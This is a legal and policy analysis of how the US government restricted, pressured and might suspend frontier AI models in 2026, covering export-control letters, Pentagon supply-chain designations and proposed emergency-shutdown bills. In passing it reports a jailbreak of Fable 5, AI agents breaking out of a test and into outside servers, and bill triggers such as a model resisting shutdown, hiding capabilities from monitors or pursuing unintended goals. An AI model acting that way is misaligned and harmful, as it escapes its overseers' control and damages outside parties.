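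The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision to send the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

The department relaxed the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. In a normal licensing system, such a condition would be based on a statute or regulation, but here the two sides negotiated it while the models were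 switched off.

Fable 5 stayed offline a few days longer. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. The controls had lasted 18 days.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June. Instead it offered the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the limited release. OpenAI had received no "is informed" letter and could legally have refused. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

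OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future releases. That process was due by 1 August, 60 days after the executive order. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and several senators have written to ask for information.

At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. A developer may still decline to take part, but it now risks receiving a letter like the one officials sent Anthropic.

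A threat of this kind can be unlawful. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a state official may not threaten to use her regulatory powers to make insurers drop an advocacy group because of its views. To rely on that case, an AI developer would have to persuade a court that offering a model is speech and that the government had threatened it rather than made a request. The developer would also have to be willing to sue an agency whose approval it needed soon.

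### What the government and Anthropic say happened

The government's version comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts it alongside Anthropic's. Sacks says that a partner trusted by both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. He says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He maintains that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that the letter was a last resort.

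Anthropic says the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that turned up a few minor software flaws. The company says officials already knew about those flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. A security researcher who reviewed the findings sided with R Street, saying the testers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask.

Kessler denied that the letter was "based on a phone call", which reports about Amazon's chief executive had suggested. He said it followed the government's own evaluation, and that a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department carries out such assessments. The department has not published an evaluation, so outsiders can't check whether the jailbreak let people do anything with Fable 5 that they couldn't already do with a rival's model, such as GPT-5.5. That would have been a reason to treat Anthropic differently.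 Otherwise, the department singled out one company for a weakness that others shared.

Amazon's reported role somewhat supports the government's account, because Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from a false alarm. Other officials' behaviour weakens that account. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models. The quick reversal is consistent with either explanation, because the company may have repaired a serious flaw in 18 days or officials may have decided that they had overreacted.

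### Whether access to a model is an export

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the risk of Chinese or Russian military intelligence getting the models is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian programmer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served.

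The other ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This ground fits better, because the section isn't confined to a few countries and mentions informing a single company that it needs a licence. However, it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a chance for public comment. The letter had no interagency review, so the department would have to show that an earlier process had identified models like these.

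Even if the models are controlled technology, the department needed an export. The answer depends on what the foreign user receives:

| What the foreign user receives | Is it an export under current rules? |
| --- | --- |
| A copy of secret model weights | Very probably |
| Answers from a hosted model | Probably not |
| An answer containing controlled technical information | Possibly, for that answer |
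| Weights that the developer has already published | Generally outside the rules |

Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions and receives answers over the internet, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. When the bureau revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that the mere ability to access a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export, and companies have relied on those opinions ever since.

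In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Critics of the letter take the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, since Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt. But a judge deciding independently what the 2018 statute means would probably give some weight to the bureau's long-held view, and little to a sudden reversal in a confidential letter. If the department claimed power over every hosted model, a court might also apply the major questions doctrine.

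The department's best reply would concern *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let someone reproduce much of the model, the department could argue that giving access amounts to handing over the technology. But according to the Harvard essay, the export rules treat a similar problem differently. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

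Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This avoids the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, and the letter required a licence for the models as a whole. To defend that broader restriction, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

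Weights are the easier case because anyone who receives them has the technology itself. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. A control on weights alone would have affected foreign employees who handle Fable 5's weights, including researchers the company might need to repair the flaw. It would not have affected ordinary users, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

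Export rules also generally exempt software that a developer has made available to everyone without restriction. The executive therefore has a plausible power over weights that a company keeps secret and a doubtful one over hosted access, which the company can withdraw anyway. It has little power to stop a company from publishing weights, the only kind of release that nobody can undo.

A sanctions order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 would have been no safer legally. The Treasury has used the act to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the act's Berman Amendment forbids using it to restrict "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify.

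### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only lawsuit against the June letter came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product with Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to set the directive aside. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a small company can't catch up after falling behind competitors that keep working. It argued that the government had exceeded both the 2018 export statute and the emergency powers statute.

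Arthur Rothrock, chief executive of an AI startup, said he sued over US export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models because nothing would stop the government from doing the same to a company like OpenAI (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Three days later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6.

Anthropic did not join the suit. It thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter, which was sensible because its main products were offline. Legion dropped its claims once the department lifted the controls (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no judge ruled on whether access is an export.

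A future challenger will have the same difficulty, because a restriction that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was legal. The 2018 statute also exempts export-control decisions from the general law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable.

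### The Defense Production Act

Export controls can only restrict a model's release, but the government could also use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make a company supply a model. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the act to make Anthropic provide its technology to the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude without the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He did not end up invoking it.

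*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a LawAI memo that predates these events, explains that Title I of the Act lets the president require a company to fill certain government contracts before its other orders. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators made. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without its usual limits was a different product. The government would have replied that it wanted the existing product with fewer contractual restrictions. That reply is stronger when the limit is a contract clause than when Anthropic has trained it into the model, because changing the model takes new work.

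Title I also allows the president to allocate materials and services. In theory, officials could reserve advanced chips for developers that meet safety conditions, which would create a partial licence to train. According to the memo, this is unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

Another section lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI to require companies to report on the training of powerful models, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. A further provision protects companies from antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Developers could use such an agreement to slow down together, which might otherwise be challenged as a conspiracy to restrict competition.

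Congress renews the Act for limited periods. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, but Hegseth evidently still thought he could use it in 2026. The LawAI memo also surveys a dozen other existing powers and concludes that a robust licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

### Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk"

When the negotiations over Claude failed, the Pentagon used its power as a customer. In early March it designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk* under two procurement laws that let it remove the company's products from its systems and forbid contractors to use them in defence work. Trump separately told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

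The designation did not forbid Anthropic to train or release anything. But the company told the courts that it was losing federal contracts and business customers and expected to lose billions in revenue, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. A government that can cause such losses can strongly influence a developer's choices even without a power to license.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one of them in March and struck it down on 27 August. The law behind it covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and she held that it didn't cover a supplier that openly insists on limits in its contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a fair procedure.

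Lin wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She thought the government's conduct contradicted its fears. It had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the technology days before calling the company a threat, and it was still discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

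The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile because the other acts on the list are hostile. Judge Gregory Katsas replied for the majority that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The majority concluded that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks.

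Extracting data needn't be malicious, which supports the majority's reading of the list. But that reading is too broad, because every supplier decides how its product will work. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under the majority's reading, a developer may lose its military customers for building a safety limit into its model.

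Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

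The administration then turned to promises from the companies themselves. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to let independent auditors check whether their AI systems work as intended. They also said they would try to keep their tools from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The second promise was evidently a response to the summer's incidents, in which Anthropic and OpenAI agents broke into outside systems.

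The accord is voluntary and includes no power to stop a release. Like a company's published constitution, it could still support a deception case, for instance against a company that advertised the audits and then skipped them.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and officials responsible for defence research and federal staffing. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. It will also examine how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better under existing laws. The force has no licensing power, but its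 members run agencies that can investigate companies or stop buying from them.

### Licensing without rules

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. This is fair for the two releases in June, since the letter to Anthropic explicitly imposed a licence requirement and OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the practice has become a system while the framework stays secret.

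The arrangement lacks nearly all the safeguards that make a licence tolerable in other industries. A reactor builder or a drug company can read the standard it has to meet, submit evidence, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. Anthropic says Lutnick's letter gave no specific national-security rationale. The think tank fears that a president could use such a system to favour an AI company in which his family had invested, or to give his own party early access to a new model, though it does not claim that either has happened. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation makes the fear more reasonable, but that finding concerned the Pentagon rather than the Commerce Department, and the appeals court rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim in the parallel case.

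Defenders of the letter can answer that nobody else could have acted in time. Congress had passed no law for a court to enforce, and an ordinary regulation takes months. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks says, criminals could have used it over the weekend. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also written days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism.

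Acting quickly on thin evidence can be reasonable. Suppose each day offline cost Anthropic and its customers $20 million, and the jailbreak could have led to $10 billion in damage. If the safeguards could be repaired in three days, a three-day shutdown would cost $60 million and be worthwhile at any chance of damage above 0.6%. An 18-day shutdown would cost $360 million and be worthwhile only if the chance were above 3.6%. Officials should therefore need better evidence for longer restrictions.

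Urgency excuses the lack of a hearing on 12 June, but not the department's failure to publish reasons in the following weeks. Nor does it excuse the administration's decision to keep the framework secret in August, when no one had to decide anything overnight. The NSA may need to keep its test questions secret, but it doesn't need to hide who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can contest it.

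Export control was also the wrong tool for the danger that Sacks described. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the letter did not require Anthropic to cut him off. It protected the public from him only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that verifies nationality could obey an identical letter by blocking foreigners and leaving the flaw unfixed for everyone else. Such a letter also would not stop a company's American staff from running a dangerous model internally.

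Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could at least replace private letters with a public control. The export regulations have a holding category, numbered 0Y521, for sensitive items that are not yet on the main list. The bureau could use it to publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer could check its model against them before launch. A public rule would remove much of the suspicion of favouritism, but it would leave open whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export at all, until Congress or a court decides.

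## Emergency orders to stop a model

The June 2026 letter restricted only foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, but four proposals in Congress would let the government stop a model for everyone. Two are House bills introduced on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents.

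The texts of the other two proposals are not public. Anthropic has shared a draft of one with members of Congress, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes its main terms. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating the other. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of that bill in September, when the senators were still discussing how much power the government should get.

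| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate negotiators' draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a listed cause | A model that the government judges unsafe |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting commerce and intelligence chiefs | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The government; details under negotiation |
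| Stages covered | Training, internal use and release | Models that a company already offers to others | Release and use | Release |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit | Not public | Not public |
| Burden of proof | On the secretary, who must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Not specified | Presumably on the department, which must persuade the judge | Not public |
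| Review | Hearing in the department, then a federal district court once the order is final | Reconsideration by the department; federal appeals court | A judge decides before the halt | Federal court |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Up to $20 million a day | Not public | Not public |

### What makes a risk imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same levels of harm and requirement that the risk be "foreseeable and material". But it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is not publicly available.

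Under this definition, only the risk has to be present, whereas in ordinary English an imminent disaster is one that is about to happen. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack in the next five years. Even if nobody is planning an attack today, the secretary could call the risk present because it already exists. The bill sets no minimum probability beyond the word "material". Because the bill also uses "catastrophic risk" on its own, a judge might insist that "imminent" must add some further requirement, but nothing in the definition shows what it would be. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to find a substantial chance that such an incident would happen before the order expires.

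The power is also too narrow because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the bill lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. The secretary could not stop later models that reach the same dangerous capabilities with computation below the threshold.

### From a provisional order to a renewed one

The secretary must start with a *provisional order*, based on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. In the order, the secretary must describe the danger and what would end the restriction.

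An order can shut a model down completely, bar one group of users or one kind of use, or let the model run only with a particular safeguard. It also covers modified versions of the model and any later model that the developer trains largely on its outputs. Otherwise a company could evade the order by transferring the dangerous capability to a new model. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not unrelated people who have already downloaded the weights.

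If each step takes as long as the bill allows, the timetable looks like this:

| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final one |
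| 135 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses |

A developer can shorten the first stage by requesting a hearing at once. If it requests one on day 1, the secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision unless a final order has replaced it. The secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

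The secretary's department conducts the hearing, and the secretary may choose the hearing officer. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. This standard is low for shutting down a product with millions of users, but sensible for the first few days.

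For a *final order*, the secretary must make a written finding that includes the facts and main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must also apply them to the model. This discourages the department from publishing methods, because without them it doesn't have to produce a technical assessment. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but can overrule that official.

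A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding based on current facts. With three renewals, a model could be offline for up to 405 days. The secretary must lift the order earlier if the developer has met the stated conditions or the risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days to a developer's request to lift it.

### When a court can step in

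No court may review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on a claim that the section or the secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. A company could therefore be offline for 45 days without a judge considering the evidence. If a shutdown costs $20 million a day, the company would lose $900 million. The exception is also oddly narrow. It plainly covers an argument that Congress had no right to pass the law, but it is less clear whether it covers an argument that the secretary used a valid law to punish a critic, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic.

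Once the order is final, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must expedite the case. The order stays in force during the suit unless the court suspends it. The court can set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, judges ask whether the secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and they tend to defer to the secretary's technical predictions.

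If courts decide that publishing weights is speech, the 45-day gap would be a serious weakness, because *Freedman* requires the government to go to court promptly. Congress could let the developer ask a judge to suspend a provisional order after, say, ten days. That would leave the government time to stop an attack and start gathering evidence.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action that bypassed it would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. This clause is one of the best parts of the bill because, without it, a president who disliked the deadlines and written findings could go back to using export-control letters.

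However, the exclusivity clause depends on the government's reason for acting. An official could say that the purpose was to keep a model away from foreign military intelligence and never mention catastrophe. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Informal pressure is even harder to control. Officials who only asked a company to delay a release, as they did with GPT-5.6, might be taking an action that limits a model, but a company that was afraid to refuse would probably also be afraid to sue.

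### The rest of the FRONTIER Act and its revision

Most of the bill resembles the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, but its penalties are higher. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and had more than $50 million in revenue over three years must publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an annual audit. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue must also hire a federally licensed private verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Developers must report critical safety incidents, including any loss of control over a model. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill lets anyone report an incident confidentially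 but dropped the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. If people are afraid to report a danger, the secretary may not know that an emergency order is needed.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws survive, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte. The current bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

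### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. It would apply to AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud-computing prices. It would cover only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

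The revenue test, read literally, excludes every new model. A model released in September 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the government could not order it shut down until 2028, when a newer model may already have replaced it. A court might avoid this result by reading "such technology" to mean the company's AI products as a whole. The homeland security secretary could also fix the problem, because the bill tells the department to update its definitions by rule.

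The secretary can act only once a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is a model's unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which have no minimum level of harm, include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A customer-service agent that gave unauthorised refunds to get better ratings might be pursuing an unintended goal. The order must be "proportionate" to the incident, so the secretary could hardly shut down a whole model over a few refunds, but the wording is open to dispute.

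A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. The department has five days to reply, and its silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, so it gets to a court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. However, the order has no expiry date, and the bill doesn't say when the secretary must lift it.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face incident. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, but the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. In the same article, Adam Thierer of R Street makes a better argument, warning that companies will meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing on safety. This objection is good against many safety rules but weak against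 requiring an off switch, since few customers choose a model based on how well its developer can turn it off.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before it adjourns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft uses the same levels of harm as the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule, since it shut down two models because of a letter that no judge had approved.

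Going to court can be quick. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and can do so without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. Judges also have less reason than a cabinet secretary to favour an ally or punish a critic, and the president can't dismiss them.

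Few judges can tell whether a model gives dangerous help to an attacker or repeats what is in textbooks. In the first hours, they would have to rely on the department's experts, much as the secretary would. They might also have to rule on an urgent request based on classified evidence that the developer could not see or answer. The main benefit of involving a judge comes a week or two later, when both sides can bring experts and the government has to defend its case before someone it did not appoint for the purpose.

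The list of causes also has gaps. It covers biological weapons but, according to Baker Botts, not chemical or nuclear ones. Biological weapons are probably the greater danger from AI because they need less equipment and can spread by themselves, but it is hard to see why a judge should be unable to stop a model that helped someone make nerve gas.

### Would these powers have covered the cases of 2026?

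The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited both the Hugging Face incident and the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The bill might not have applied to either case.

In June, the government complained that a user could get around the safeguards on Fable 5 and obtain a cyber weapon. Nobody claimed that the model had resisted a shutdown, pursued its own goal or caused $100 million in damage. Fable 5 was also three days old, so it had earned nothing in the previous year.

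Under the FRONTIER Act, the result would depend on whose account is true. If the jailbreak gave people a usable cyber weapon, the secretary could probably have issued a provisional order that evening. Anthropic says other public models could find the same flaws, so it would have argued that this help was already "publicly available". But the bill's exclusion for public information covers only information available from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so the government could reply that a rival's equally dangerous model is no defence. The two provisions support opposite results, and Congress should decide which one applies.

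A provisional order served on 12 June would have applied to American users as well as foreign ones and lapsed by 27 July. Anthropic would have received written reasons and conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have had a copy by 15 June. But if the order had ended after 18 days, as the real controls did, no court would have reviewed the evidence under this bill either. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have had to convince a judge on the first evening or leave the model online over the weekend.

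The Hugging Face incident involved an internal research model during a test. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and models that nobody outside the company can use. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the exclusion for internal models would still apply, because OpenAI had never offered the model to anyone.

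The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and its emergency power has no exception for testing. If the model was above the compute threshold, the secretary could have reasoned that agents able to break into one company's servers without permission might next do a billion dollars' damage to another's. The actual damage was far smaller, but the power requires only a risk of that much harm. A judge applying Anthropic's draft could have reasoned the same way, since escape from control is on its list, but might have wanted stronger evidence that the next attack would do that much damage. By the time OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, though, an order would mainly have kept the model switched off while investigators worked.

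### How long emergencies last

Any of these powers could outlast the danger that justified it. The best American evidence is the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which Congress wrote to stop emergency powers from lasting too long. A Senate committee had found four old emergencies still in force, one dating from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and each house of Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

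These limits have achieved little. A president can renew an emergency by issuing a brief notice, and Congress ignored the six-monthly reviews for decades. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents renewed the emergency every year for more than four decades. By the end of 2025, presidents had declared more than 80 emergencies under the Act, and more than 40 were still in force.

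Through 2025, Congress had ended one emergency by resolution under the Act, the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, which President Biden had already announced he would end that May. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions. The original Act let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that unconstitutional. Congress now usually needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

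The comparison with AI is imperfect because most of the surviving emergencies support economic sanctions, and few officials in Washington are eager to lift sanctions on a hostile government. By contrast, a developer whose model was offline would press every day for the order to end, and the FRONTIER Act requires a new finding, which a court can review, every 90 days. But the Act lets the secretary who issued the order renew it, and a secretary who had warned of catastrophe would find it awkward to admit three months later that the danger had been small. It also sets no limit on an order's total length and gives Congress no vote.

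### Ackerman's rising majorities

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger limit on emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A president could declare an emergency alone for only a week or two. Congress could then extend it for two months by a simple majority. A second extension would take 60% of the vote, a third 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. An emergency lasts 21 days, the first extension takes a majority of the National Assembly, and later ones take 60%.

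The reasoning is that fear makes legislators vote for almost anything just after an attack, but a growing minority will object as the fear fades. The emergency ends unless legislators vote to extend it, so its supporters have to keep winning votes, whereas under the National Emergencies Act its opponents have to win a vote to end it.

The table shows what Ackerman's rule would require in the Congress that meets in January 2027, assuming Democrats hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, every member votes, and every Democrat wants to keep a model offline.

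| Extension | Share needed | Votes in House and Senate | Republican votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Majority | 218 and 51 | None |
| Second | 60% | 261 and 60 | 2 and 4 |
| Third | 70% | 305 and 70 | 46 and 14 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 348 and 80 | 89 and 24 |

One party could therefore keep a model offline for about two and a half months. Keeping it offline for more than about six and a half months would require nearly everyone's agreement.

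Ackerman was writing mainly about detaining suspected terrorists, and his critics were responding to that. David Cole, another legal scholar, objected that the scheme would let the government lock up innocent people without real grounds, and that elected politicians are poor protectors of unpopular minorities. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge argued that separate rules for emergencies could make extraordinary powers look normal. Adrian Vermeule called some of Ackerman's proposed limits self-defeating, because politicians who panic as badly as Ackerman thinks would be unlikely to adopt or respect them.

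The last objection is partly right. One Congress can't stop a later one from extending an emergency by ordinary statute, so a majority and a willing president could bypass the 80% rule. But they would have to do it openly, which is harder than letting a president sign a renewal notice.

For AI, the main difficulty is that the danger may not fade. A city usually becomes calmer in the months after a terrorist attack, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in January can still do so in July. Under Ackerman's rule, 21 senators could then allow it back online. Congress would also be voting on one company's product while that company lobbied wavering members. Few members could judge the technical evidence.

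It would be better to require stronger evidence the longer an order lasts. The secretary could act alone for 14 days on adequate evidence. To renew the order, the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was more likely real than not, and after about four months it would need clear and convincing evidence. The emergency power should end after a year. If the model was still too dangerous, Congress should have to pass an ordinary law, or a licensing authority should refuse the model under published rules.

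## Emergency exceptions that permit what the law forbids

Governments also use emergencies to loosen limits. Many laws that ban a product or require a licence for it let officials set the rule aside when delay seems worse than the risk. If officials do this often enough, the danger the legislature wanted to remove comes back.

Such exceptions take several forms. An exemption lets someone do what a ban forbids. Faster approval still requires a licence, but less evidence to get one. An exclusion puts a whole field, usually defence, outside the law from the start, so nobody has to show an emergency exists.

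### Pesticide exemptions in the United States

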